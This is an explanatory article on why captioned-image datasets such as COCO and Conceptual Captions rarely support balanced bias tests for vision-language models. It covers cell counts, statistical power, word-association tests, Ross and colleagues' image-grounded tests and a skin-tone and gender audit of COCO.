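# Demographic imbalance in captioned-image datasets, and why balanced bias tests are hard to build from them

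## What a bias test needs from its pictures

A captioned-image dataset pairs each picture with a text that describes or accompanies it. For COCO, human annotators wrote five captions for every photograph. Conceptual Captions adapts its captions from alt text, which web pages attach to images for people who cannot see them. Developers train vision-language models on pairs like these. Some of these models, such as CLIP, score how well a picture and a text match, which is enough to run an image search or sort photographs into categories. Others write captions or answer questions about a picture. Researchers also search these datasets for pictures to test whether a finished model treats groups of people differently. Such a test needs pictures of different groups in the same roles and settings, and the datasets contain far fewer of these than their size suggests.

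*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. A bias test measures this with a fixed set of pictures, a fixed set of texts and a score.

*VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests that can check whether a model links a word such as "doctor" to men. The first presents a picture of a doctor with a patient and compares the model's scores for "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". It measures the gap in accuracy between doctors who look like men and doctors who look like women. The second ranks pictures against a neutral phrase, "the doctor and their patient", and counts the men and women in the top-ranked pictures. Chat-style models can be tested more directly. *Mechanism-Level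 Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment in which such models were asked whether a photo contains a man, or a woman, of a given occupation.

A bias test needs pictures of both male and female doctors. It also needs pictures of people in a comparison role, such as nurses, because only a comparison can show whether a model favors "his" for doctors in particular or for everybody.

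### Filling the cells

A bias test that uses pictures has to show each group in each role. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, illustrate this with an imaginary dataset of two genders and two occupations. A test on words alone needs four items: "man", "woman", "lawyer" and "teacher". A test with pictures needs twelve. "Lawyer" and "teacher" can each be paired with a picture of a male lawyer, a female lawyer, a male teacher or a female teacher, which makes eight items. "Man" and "woman" can each be paired with a picture of any man or any woman, which makes four more. For all twelve, the tester has to find only the four kinds of picture. Each kind is a cell, meaning one combination of the attributes under test, and a balanced set has the same number of pictures in every cell.

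Balance has a price, and the price is easy to work out. The largest balanced set that a source can supply equals the number of cells times the count in the smallest cell. Take an invented source with 740 usable pictures:

| | Doctor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Man, lighter skin | 240 | 30 |
| Woman, lighter skin | 90 | 310 |
| Man, darker skin | 22 | 6 |
| Woman, darker skin | 4 | 38 |

The smallest of the eight cells, darker-skinned women doctors, holds four pictures, so a balanced set can take only four from each cell. That makes 32 pictures and leaves the other 708 unused. Adding a thousand lighter-skinned male doctors would not enlarge the set. Adding two darker-skinned women doctors would raise it to 48, but adding more would not help because there are only six darker-skinned male nurses. Ignoring skin tone merges the table into four cells of 262, 94, 36 and 348, and the balanced set grows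 to 4 × 36 = 144. Each attribute that a tester adds multiplies the number of cells and spreads the same pictures more thinly across them, and if any cell is empty, no balanced set is possible.

Hall and colleagues required five pictures in each cell. A scene with one person has two cells per occupation, and a scene with two people has four, because the doctor and the patient, for example, can each look like a man or a woman. Six cells of five pictures make 30 per occupation, or 690 across 23 occupations. Hall and colleagues dropped any occupation for which they could not fill every cell. For instance, they did not find five usable pictures of a female plumber with a male client. They acknowledge that dropping these occupations favors those in which the web already shows both women and men at work. A model's bias would perhaps be worst in other occupations.

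### When equal counts matter

Many researchers balance their test sets by default. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, uses gender-balanced validation sets throughout, including one drawn from a pool of only 371 single-person pictures. Whether a test needs a balanced set depends on how it is scored.

A test that compares error rates group by group does not need equal groups. It needs enough pictures in the smaller one. Write p₁ and p₂ for the rates at which the model gets the two groups right, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of pictures. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone moves it, is

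SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 20 pictures of women doctors, 2,000 of men doctors and both rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is about 0.11. At the usual 5% level, a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 22 points, to be detected. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 pictures of women, so even two million pictures of men would leave the threshold at 22 points. Discarding 1,980 pictures of men to balance the groups would make this kind of test worse, raising the threshold to 31 points.

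The test would detect a true gap of exactly 22 points only about half the time, so the smallest gap it can reliably detect is somewhat larger. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for calculating in advance how many pictures a test needs. Detecting a true gap of 10 points four times out of five, with rates near one half, takes roughly 390 pictures in each group. The formula also shows that an equal split is not always best for a fixed total number of pictures, because the best split is proportional to the standard deviations of the two groups. If a model is right half the time for one group and 90% of the time for the other, the tester should collect about five pictures of the first group for every three of the second.

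By this standard, VisoGender is large enough to answer only some questions. It has 115 single-person pictures per gender across all 23 occupations. For doctors alone, it has fifteen pictures per gender, even counting the two-person scenes, so when rates are near one half, any gap under about 36 points could be due to chance.

The formula becomes unreliable for very small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use a Bayesian calculation for these groups and chart how extreme a result must be to count as evidence. If a system turns down 30% of people overall, at least six refusals in a group of ten count as evidence of a disadvantage. If it turns down half, the threshold is nine. If it turns down 90%, no group smaller than 35 can show a disadvantage, even when the system refuses every member. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026)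 recommends publishing the group counts, the confidence intervals and the smallest detectable effect along with the score, and treating a group too small to test as unresolved. If there are too few darker-skinned women doctors to test, the lack of a finding for them leaves the question of bias open.

In tests that rank or retrieve pictures, however, scores also depend on each group's share of the pool. In the invented table, 262 of the 356 doctors are men, so a search engine that picked doctors at random would return about 74% men. A score measured against an even split would show a bias that comes entirely from the pool. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on COCO in *Balancing the Picture*. A random ranker looked biased towards men on one common score, but the apparent bias averaged out to zero once they had equalised the numbers of men and women.

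This makes some published figures hard to interpret. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 64% of the pictures CLIP returned for gender-neutral queries on a COCO test set showed men. That figure means little without knowing how many of the test set's pictures showed men. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of healthcare roles, treats an even spread of groups among the top results as a sign that the model has no bias for that role, but this holds only if the groups were evenly represented in the pool.

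A tester can score a model against each group's share of the pool instead of an even split. This removes the error on average, but the score is still unreliable for very small groups. Darker-skinned women are 4 of the 356 invented doctors, so a random top ten would include none of them about 90% of the time. Their absence from a model's top ten is therefore not evidence of bias.

The two sorts of test can show opposite biases even on a balanced set, so running only one gives an incomplete result and may get the direction of the bias wrong. On VisoGender's two-person pictures, CLIP was 27 points more accurate at choosing pronouns for women than for men. But when it was given a neutral phrase and a pool with equal numbers of men and women, about 58% of the results it returned were men.

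### Missing, unfindable, or in another setting

A tester who goes looking for pictures in a captioned-image dataset can fail for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes a dataset does not contain the pictures a bias test needs. Ross and colleagues found too few images of some groups in COCO and Conceptual Captions to fill most existing bias tests, so they turned to Google Images. Searching the same dataset more closely does not help in such cases, and the tester has to find another source or make the pictures.

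Sometimes a dataset contains suitable pictures that a text search can't find. The caption "a doctor talks to a patient" may belong to a photograph of a woman, but a search for "woman" will not return it. Researchers who use COCO commonly take gender labels from the captions. They count a picture as female if its captions contain feminine words and no masculine ones, and as male if the reverse is true. Smith and colleagues point out that this rule mislabels few pictures but leaves many out. About 64% of COCO's images get no gender label, because they show nobody, their captions mention both genders, or the annotators wrote "person". People can add missing labels by looking at the pictures, but this takes time.

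Even when pictures of each group exist and can be found, they may show the groups in different settings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *REVISE* that women in COCO appear more often indoors, in shopping and dining scenes and near furniture and appliances, while men appear more often outdoors, on sports fields and near vehicles. People with lighter skin appear more often in homes and hotels, and people with darker skin more often in outdoor transport scenes.

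Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how well gender can be predicted from a picture's setting. They trained classifiers to guess COCO's gender labels after hiding parts of the picture, and scored the guesses by AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). Classifiers scored 70.8% when a rectangle covered every person and only the background was visible. Classifiers given only the image's average colour, which is just three numbers, scored 58.0%, probably because so many of the men stand on grass. Meister and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the hiding experiments with equal numbers of men and women.

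If the male doctors in the doctor test mostly wear surgical gowns and the female doctors mostly sit at desks, a model that links "doctor" with gowns will score the same as one that links it with men. The link between gender and gowns is a spurious correlation, and equal counts in every cell do not remove it.

### What the labels record

All of this requires knowing which cell each picture belongs in, and usually nobody has asked the people in the photographs their gender. Hall and colleagues therefore refer to perceived gender presentation, which an annotator infers from face, hair and clothing and which may differ from what the person would say. Labels derived from captions are also perceptions, but indirect ones, because they record how the caption writer saw the person. Most of these test sets also allow only two genders, so non-binary people are either left out or put in the wrong cell.

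For some purposes, labels should record how people are perceived. The model has only the picture, so a test of whether it treats people who look like women differently should label people by their appearance. These labels are weaker evidence for claims about women as a group, or about anyone whose identity does not show in a photograph.

Perceived race is harder to label because the categories change from one society to the next. Lee and colleagues describe computer-vision studies that use anywhere from two to seven racial categories. Many researchers label skin tone instead, usually on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which they often split into lighter (1 to 3) and darker (4 to 6). Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Barrett, Chen and Zhang recount in *Skin Deep* (2023) that the first version was explicitly for white people, and that later revisions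 still represented Black and Asian skin less well than white skin. The scale also misses differences in hue, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gives this as one reason for the newer Monk scale, which has ten tones.

Both scales measure skin tone, not race. Wang and colleagues use skin tone as a stand-in for race but call it a poor one. A test that compares only lighter and darker skin would miss a bias against East Asian doctors, for example.

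Annotators can still disagree about skin tone when they use a finer scale. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' labels for 1,000 people on the Monk scale. The annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one step of each other 88% of the time. The paper notes that strong light can make a person at the darkest step look like a 3. In an experiment with 165 participants, Barrett and colleagues found that the order of the scale and the presence of a face in the image also affected how far people agreed. However, *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports reliable labels from trained annotators, provided that they come from a range of regions.

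An error of one step on a skin-tone scale matters little in the middle of a range, but near the dividing line between lighter and darker it can put a person in the wrong group. These errors distort small cells most. If annotators label two of the 90 lighter-skinned women doctors in the invented table as darker-skinned, the cell for darker-skinned women doctors grows from four pictures to six, and a third of them do not belong there.

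## One family of bias tests, three image sources

Ross and colleagues wanted to add images to existing bias tests for words, not to audit COCO and Conceptual Captions. They turned to Google Images only when the two datasets did not have enough images. Their 2020 preprint covered two models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT. The version published in 2021 covers four and changes at least one important figure.

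### The word-association test

Psychologists look for unconscious associations with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words or faces into paired categories. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced an equivalent for language models, the Word Embedding Association Test. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be read as a direction in space. Words that people use in similar ways have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures this similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

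The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's names and women's names. It also takes two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. For a single target word w, the score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the name lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The effect size compares the two groups of names:

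d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

A positive d means men's names lean further towards career words than women's names do, and a negative d means the reverse. When the two groups have equal numbers of names, d stays between −2 and 2. It reaches one of these limits when all the men's names share one score and all the women's names share another, however close the two scores are. So d measures how cleanly the groups separate, and a tiny but consistent difference can produce a very large value.

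A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. It pools the names, splits them at random into two groups and counts how often a random split gives a bigger difference than the real one. Suppose John scores 0.05, Paul 0.03, Amy 0.01 and Joan −0.01. The group means differ by 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so d is about 1.8, close to the maximum. But there are only six ways to divide four names into a first and second pair, so chance would produce a split this extreme one time in six. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) therefore warns that a large effect size does not guarantee strong statistical significance.

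The permutation test is also one-sided, so a strongly negative effect, where the model's associations run against the expected stereotype, never counts as significant. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) adds that the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove the absence of one. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias, which is a problem for positive results.

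Later researchers extended the test beyond single words. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) put the words into simple sentences and compared the embeddings of whole sentences. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) used the embedding of one word within a sentence. Ross and colleagues used all three types of embedding (word, sentence and word in context), which quite often give different results.

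### Adding the pictures

VisualBERT and ViLBERT take a picture and a caption together, so their embedding for "lawyer" depends on the picture, and the word has no single position to measure. Ross and colleagues therefore split each attribute set in two. With men as X and women as Y, the set A becomes A_x, the word "lawyer" with pictures of male lawyers, and A_y, the same word with pictures of female lawyers. B splits the same way for teachers. These splits produce the four cells of their imaginary dataset and require every attribute to appear once with each group.

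The requirement applies even to gendered words. In Ross and colleagues' files for the science-and-arts test, the men's and women's folders each contain numbered pictures for the same list of words, from "aunt" to "technology", so the men's folder includes pictures for "aunt".

Ross and colleagues considered another design, with both groups in each picture, such as a male and a female teacher together. They rejected it because such pictures are hard to find and sometimes may not exist. They also thought it less realistic, since a deployed model will not usually receive pictures balanced like this.

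### What each source supplied

The family has thirteen tests, six on gender and seven on race. The last race test concerns the stereotype of the angry Black woman, so it also involves gender. The numbers of pictures follow; a dash means that Ross and colleagues could not build the test from that source.

| Attributes | Groups | Google Images | COCO | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | Men, women | 780 | 254 | 203 |
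| Occupations | Men, women | 960 | 229 | 171 |
| Science / arts | Men, women | 718 | – | – |
| Pleasant / unpleasant | Men, women | 1,680 | – | – |
| Competence | Men, women | 560 | – | – |
| Likeability | Men, women | 480 | – | – |
| Pleasant / unpleasant | European American, African American | 1,648 | – | – |
| Career / family | European American, African American | 748 | – | – |
| Science / arts | European American, African American | 522 | – | – |
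| Competence | European American, African American | 440 | – | – |
| Likeability | European American, African American | 360 | – | – |
| Occupations | European American, African American | 928 | – | – |
| Angry / relaxed | Black women, white women | 760 | – | – |

COCO and Conceptual Captions each supplied the images for the same two gender tests and for no race test. Ross and colleagues attribute this to a lack of gender and racial diversity in the datasets. This is probably part of the reason, since COCO shows far fewer people from some groups than from others. But their search method would have produced much the same result for race even in a perfectly diverse dataset.

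They searched the captions for keywords, but the race tests identify groups by first names. For example, the test for the angry Black woman stereotype, from May and colleagues, uses names that Americans associate with Black women and with white women. COCO's annotators were describing strangers whose names they didn't know, and the makers of Conceptual Captions removed names from their captions. Searching for these names will therefore find almost nothing, whoever is in the pictures. The gender tests also use names, but a searcher can use "man" and "woman" instead, which captions do contain. There are no similar substitutes for race unless the caption mentions it.

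The wording of captions may also explain why four of the six gender tests failed. A caption may well mention a kitchen or an office, which would help with the career-and-family test, but caption writers seldom have a reason to call someone competent or likeable. Google Images can return pictures for such words because it does not depend on one-sentence descriptions.

The dashes also do not prove that no such pictures exist, because Ross and colleagues searched only the validation split of each dataset, the part that developers hold back from training to check a model's progress. A validation split can still include many people. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* labelled the skin colour and perceived gender of 28,315 people in COCO's 2014 validation set. The yields of 254 and 229 pictures came from a keyword search of part of COCO, so they do not show how many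 suitable pictures annotators would find by looking through the whole dataset.

For Google Images, Ross and colleagues took the top-ranked results of each search and hired no crowdworkers. This provided enough images for every test, although a search engine's ranking can introduce its own stereotypes. The labels record perceived gender and race, and Ross and colleagues expect preconceived ideas about identity to affect the labels' accuracy.

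Ross and colleagues report a total of 10,228 pictures from all three sources, but their counts for the individual tests sum to more than that. The thirteen Google tests alone sum to 10,584, and adding the COCO and Conceptual Captions tests brings the sum to 11,441. The published version repeats both the total and the counts for each test, and the description of the files in the project's repository does not explain the difference. Perhaps some pictures are used in more than one test and the total counts them only once.

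The tests are also less balanced than described. Ross and colleagues write that each test has an equal number of pictures for every pairing of group and attribute. But three of the tests have odd numbers of pictures (229, 203 and 171), so if each picture counts towards one gender, those tests cannot have equal numbers of men and women. COCO's other test has 254 pictures, which cannot be divided equally among four pairings. The imbalance could be as small as one picture, but the published counts do not show how many pictures each pairing has.

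### Three experiments

Ross and colleagues used the pictures to ask three questions about the models. The experiments differ in which pictures enter the score.

The first experiment asks whether a model has social biases at all, whatever picture it receives. Each target is compared with the attributes in all their pictures:

S₁ = Σ s(x, A_x ∪ A_y, B_x ∪ B_y) − Σ s(y, A_x ∪ A_y, B_x ∪ B_y)

The first sum runs over all x in X, and the second over all y in Y. In the example, the experiment uses pictures of both male and female lawyers and teachers to measure whether "man" is closer to "lawyer", relative to "teacher", than "woman" is.

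ViLBERT linked men to stereotypically male occupations on all three readings, with effect sizes of 0.86 for words, 0.95 for sentences and 1.53 for words in context. VisualBERT and ViLBERT both linked European American names to competence more strongly than they linked African American names to it, with effect sizes between 0.75 and 1.28. In the word-level test of gender and pleasantness, both models placed women closer than men to the pleasant words, contrary to the expected stereotype. The effect sizes were −0.66 for VisualBERT and −0.91 for ViLBERT.

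The published version has 156 results, from thirteen tests with three readings on each of four models, and 83 of them were significant at the 5% level. Of those 83, 36 came from words in context, 24 from sentences and 23 from single words. Ross and colleagues say it is unclear which reading is the most sensitive, or which best predicts how a finished system would behave.

The second experiment asks whether a picture can overrule a bias. It keeps only the pictures that match the target's own group:

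S₂ = Σ s(x, A_x, B_x) − Σ s(y, A_y, B_y)

The test now compares "woman" only with female lawyers and female teachers, and "man" only with male ones. If the model used the visual evidence that women were doing both jobs, the effect should shrink towards zero. Ross and colleagues conclude that it mostly does not, and that the models' existing biases tend to outweigh what the picture shows.

The detailed figures are more mixed than this. On gender and occupation, the matching pictures cut ViLBERT's word-level effect from 0.86 to 0.05 but barely changed its effect for words in context, from 1.53 to 1.46. On race and pleasantness, the word-level effects rose from 0.23 to 1.55 for VisualBERT and from 0.31 to 1.03 for ViLBERT. The paper's summary counts add up to 84 significant results, one more than in the first experiment, although Ross and colleagues write that there were fewer and take this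 as a sign that pictures help a little.

The result is hard to interpret in any case, because only half of the matching pictures go against the stereotype. If the model associates lawyers with men and teachers with women, a picture of a female lawyer goes against the stereotype, but one of a female teacher fits it. The tables may also contain an error, because the figures for the science-and-arts test are the same to two decimal places in both experiments, for every model and every reading.

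The third experiment asks how much of the bias comes from language and how much from vision. One version keeps the target word fixed and swaps the pictures of one group for those of the other:

S₃ = ½ ( | Σ s(x, A_x, B_x) − Σ s(x, A_y, B_y) | + | Σ s(y, A_y, B_y) − Σ s(y, A_x, B_x) | )

If the pictures made no difference, each pair of sums would cancel. Ross and colleagues report effects of 0.42 for ViLBERT and 0.467 for VisualBERT, with 12% of the tests significant, and infer that language contributes more than vision. The effect sizes are weak evidence here because the vertical bars make negative differences positive, so random variation alone would push the score above zero. The share of significant tests is a better guide, and 12% is not far above the 5% expected by chance.

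In the other version, Ross and colleagues masked either the target and attribute words or the image regions that showed people, then measured the remaining bias. They could not mask images for VisualBERT, because its developers never masked image regions in training. For ViLBERT, masking made little difference. Neither kind of masking moved the effect by more than 0.15 from its value in the first experiment on any of the thirteen tests. For example, the sentence-level effect on gender and occupation was 0.95 in the first experiment, 1.08 with the words masked and 0.91 with the people masked.

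The experiment cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. One is that words and people carry the same bias, so either alone is enough to produce the effect. The other is that some of the effect comes from the background, such as a football pitch or a kitchen, which stays visible when the people are masked. Meister and colleagues later showed how much the background in COCO images reveals about gender.

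In both the preprint and the published version, Ross and colleagues are inconsistent about the role of vision. They write in one place that vision and language both play a significant role, but suggest in another that biases in language may be so strong that vision adds nothing to them. How much each matters probably depends on the model. VL-BERT, one of the two models added for publication, seemed to rely mostly on language.

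These results are about models from 2019 and should not be applied to current ones. Malik and Johansson (2022) compared models' predictions for pictures that did and did not fit a stereotype. They found that a newer model, FLAVA, seemed to respond more to the picture and less to the stereotype than VisualBERT and LXMERT did. Researchers have since focused largely on CLIP. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites a finding that CLIP rated "a smiling housewife" a better match than "an astronaut" for pictures of female astronauts.

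### Whether the sources agree

The two tests for which all three sources had enough images can be used to check whether bias scores depend on the image source. If a score measures a property of the model, it should stay roughly the same when the images come from a different source. Ross and colleagues write that the results from COCO and Conceptual Captions are generally consistent with those from Google Images.

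The preprint contained a counterexample. For VisualBERT on gender and occupation, Ross and colleagues reported a word-level effect of 0.91 with Google's pictures and −0.07 with COCO's. The published version gives 0.02 instead of 0.91, without explanation, so the word-level effect is now close to zero with both sources. The published figures for the first experiment show that the two sources still give different results in the other two readings. In this table, each model's "own dataset" is the one its developers trained it on, which is COCO for VisualBERT and LXMERT, and Conceptual Captions for ViLBERT and VL-BERT.

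| Model and reading | Career / family, Google | Career / family, own dataset | Occupations, Google | Occupations, own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT, word | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| VisualBERT, sentence | −0.18 | 0.28 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| VisualBERT, in context | −0.61 | −0.20 | 0.98 | −0.32 |
| ViLBERT, word | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ViLBERT, sentence | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
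| ViLBERT, in context | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| LXMERT, word | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| LXMERT, sentence | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.32 | −0.18 |
| LXMERT, in context | 0.17 | 1.53 | 0.52 | −0.14 |
| VL-BERT, word | 1.61 | −0.14 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| VL-BERT, sentence | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| VL-BERT, in context | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

(The published table heads two columns "ViLBERT". The order of the models elsewhere in the paper indicates that the second is VL-BERT.)

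The claim of consistency holds well for ViLBERT but not for the other models. ViLBERT's effects are all positive with both sources, and five of its six pairs differ by 0.22 or less. Across all 24 pairs in the table, eight change sign and ten differ by more than half a standard deviation. For example, VisualBERT's sentence-level occupation test shows a fairly strong bias in favor of men with Google's pictures, but a weak effect in the opposite direction with COCO's.

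Ross and colleagues also give inconsistent accounts of how unfamiliar pictures change the results. Their description of the dataset says the differences between familiar and unfamiliar pictures "appear to be small", but their discussion says that moving to a new dataset "amplifies biases". The table supports neither statement as a general rule. On occupations, the effect is higher with Google's pictures in all twelve comparisons, by 0.70 on average, but on career and family it is lower in nine of the twelve.

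If unfamiliarity itself amplified bias, it should do so on both tests. The pattern fits better with something particular to the pictures, such as how Google's results portray men and women at work. But the twelve comparisons are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be, because they reuse the same few picture sets with different models and readings. Ross and colleagues also report no confidence intervals for the effects, so some of the gaps could come from the small number of pictures in the COCO and Conceptual Captions sets.

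Ross and colleagues tested each model only on Google's pictures and those from its own dataset, so whenever the source changed, the pictures also went from familiar to unfamiliar. Testing VisualBERT on Conceptual Captions pictures and ViLBERT on COCO pictures would have helped to separate the effect of source from that of familiarity. They had both sets but report no such test.

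## COCO: who appears in it and how they are described

Ross and colleagues' search of COCO's captions did not establish how many suitable pictures the dataset holds. In 2021, another team had annotators look at the people in COCO one by one. They found many women, far fewer people with darker skin, and very few darker-skinned women.

### A dataset about objects

In *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues describe a dataset for teaching computers to recognise ordinary objects in cluttered scenes. They took most of their candidate objects from earlier datasets and lists of common words, and asked children aged four to eight to name everything they could see around them. They chose 91 of the 272 candidates and released 80 of those in 2014, including "person". The 272 candidates include no occupations and no groups of people, such as women or children.

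The photographs come from Flickr, where amateurs share pictures. Searching for one object mostly returns tidy pictures of it, large and centered. Lin and colleagues wanted everyday scenes, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned pictures containing many other things. They also paired objects with 40 kinds of scene, took at most five pictures by one photographer from a short period, and had crowdworkers remove any that were still too tidy.

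This procedure does not control who appears. COCO shows whoever Flickr users photographed near objects such as cars and dining tables. Some of these people are at work, since the 40 scenes include an office, a factory, a classroom and a hospital room, but Lin and colleagues chose those scenes because they often contain the listed objects. A clear portrait of a doctor facing the camera would suit a bias test well, but it resembles the pictures they were trying to exclude.

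The choice of objects probably affected the mix of people too. The list includes surfboards, snowboards, skateboards and baseball bats. Tang, Du and colleagues report in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) that 90% of COCO's surfboard pictures show only men.

Crowdworkers wrote COCO's captions, following instructions reproduced in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015). They had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and leave out unimportant details and proper names. The instructions do not mention gender, race or occupation, so each writer decided whether these were important enough to mention.

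A tester who searches for "doctor" therefore depends on at least one of five strangers having used the word. Chen and colleagues give a simple model of this. Suppose that each writer uses a word with probability p when the thing it names is in the picture, and that the writers choose independently. The chance that at least one of five captions contains the word is then

1 − (1 − p)⁵

The probability p that a caption writer uses the word is high for "elephant", because few people would leave an elephant out and there is no other common word for it. It could be much lower for an occupation. With five independently written captions per image, a search for "doctor" would find about 83% of the pictures of doctors if p were 30%, and about 23% if p were 5%.

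### Counting the people

Dora Zhao, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky report the 2021 audit in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. They started with the 40,504 pictures in COCO's 2014 validation set and kept only people who appear large enough to judge, those whose surrounding rectangle covers at least 5,500 pixels (about 74 by 74). This left 28,315 people in 15,762 pictures.

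Three crowdworkers labelled each person, choosing a step on the Fitzpatrick scale and one of two genders. They could answer "unsure" to either question. The auditors accepted only workers who had completed over 1,000 tasks with a 98% acceptance rate. They prepared 57 pictures on which five annotators had agreed, and included five of these in every batch of 50. Workers could submit a batch only if they had labelled those five correctly. The majority of the three labels decided each person's gender and skin colour.

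The auditors found that workers from different demographic groups disagreed about as often as workers from the same group. They compared the two because most of the workers were white (77.1%) and male (63.2%), which might have affected the labels. On skin colour, pairs from the same racial group differed by 0.870 steps on average and mixed pairs by 0.857. A different mix of workers would therefore probably have produced similar labels, although this check cannot detect a mistake that all the workers tended to make. Differences of this size still matter for people near the line between lighter and darker skin.

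The auditors also gave each picture an overall label based on the largest person in it. If the second-largest person was of the opposite gender and more than half as large, they labelled the picture as showing both genders.

| | Share of people | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Women | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| Lighter skin | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| Darker skin | 8.1% | 7.0% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because the annotators were often unsure or disagreed, and because some pictures show both groups. Counted by person, lighter skin is 7.5 times as common as darker skin, and men are twice as common as women. Counted by picture, the skin-colour ratio rises to 9.2 to 1. This is probably because darker-skinned people are less likely to be the largest person in a picture. Wang and colleagues analysed the same labels and found that the darker a person's skin, the smaller the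 person tends to be in the picture and the further from its centre. Darker-skinned people may also be more likely to fall below the size limit, in which case COCO contains somewhat more of them than the audit suggests, though a bias test could hardly use people that small.

The shortage is worst for women with darker skin. Women make up 25.7% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people but only 20.6% of the pictures of darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned women appear in 226 of the 15,762 pictures, or 1.4%, and lighter-skinned men appear about 23 times as often.

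People with the darkest skin are rarer still. Annotators placed only 3.6% of people at step 5 or 6, less than half of the darker group. Most of the rest of that group are people at step 4, the step closest to the lighter group, or people the annotators agreed were darker but placed at different steps.

### How large a balanced set could be

Multiplying the number of cells by the count in the smallest one gives these limits for the audited pictures:

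| Attributes under test | Cells | Pictures in the smallest cell | Largest balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | about 3,300 | about 6,600 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 1,096 | 2,192 |
| Gender and skin colour | 4 | 226 | 904 |
| Gender, skin colour and 20 occupations | 80 | 11 at best | 880 at best |

COCO has enough pictures for a test of gender alone. A test of gender and skin colour together can use at most 904 pictures, or 226 in each of the four cells. If a model is right about half the time, a gap of less than about 9 percentage points between two cells could be due to chance. This is enough to detect a large bias, provided the test does not also control for what the people are doing.

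Adding occupations makes the test nearly useless. Dividing 226 pictures among 20 occupations leaves about 11 for each, and with 11 pictures per cell, any gap under about 42 points could be due to chance. This assumes that all 226 pictures show women working in the 20 chosen occupations, divided equally among them. COCO's pictures of beaches, kitchens and streets will fall far short of that, and some of the 226 presumably show girls. If one picture in ten showed a recognisable occupation, each occupation would have about one picture.

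A tester could add COCO's 2014 training set, which is about twice the size of the validation set. If it has the same mix of people, the two sets together hold about 690 pictures of darker-skinned women, or 34 per occupation in the best case. Gaps under about 24 points could still be due to chance. The training pictures are also a poor test for any model trained on them. The 2014 test set would not help a caption search, since Chen and colleagues kept its captions private.

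Researchers still use the audit's labels. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) uses 10,780 COCO pictures and sets aside a fifth of them, 2,156, for testing. A random fifth of the 226 pictures of darker-skinned women would be only about 45.

### Gender labels taken from captions

Before the audit, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, labelled COCO's pictures by gender with a simple version of the caption rule. They looked only for the words "man" and "woman", and removed pictures whose captions contained both. (The lead author is Jieyu Zhao, not the Dora Zhao of the 2021 audit.)

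They used these labels to measure how far each object in COCO goes with one gender:

b = c(object, man) / [ c(object, man) + c(object, woman) ]

Here c is the number of pictures with both the object and the gender label. Zhao and colleagues treated any score above 0.5 as a bias towards men. Of the 66 objects that appear often enough with people, 86.6% scored above 0.5, and the average score for those objects was 0.65.

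These scores reflect the surplus of men in COCO as well as any link between an object and gender. Smith and colleagues later labelled the 2017 training set using longer lists of gendered words, and 72% of the pictures that got a label were labelled male. An object with no connection to gender would therefore score about 0.72, so a score of 0.65 mostly reflects that surplus. A few objects do stand out, such as surfboards, which score well above 0.72, and knives, forks and spoons, which lean towards women.

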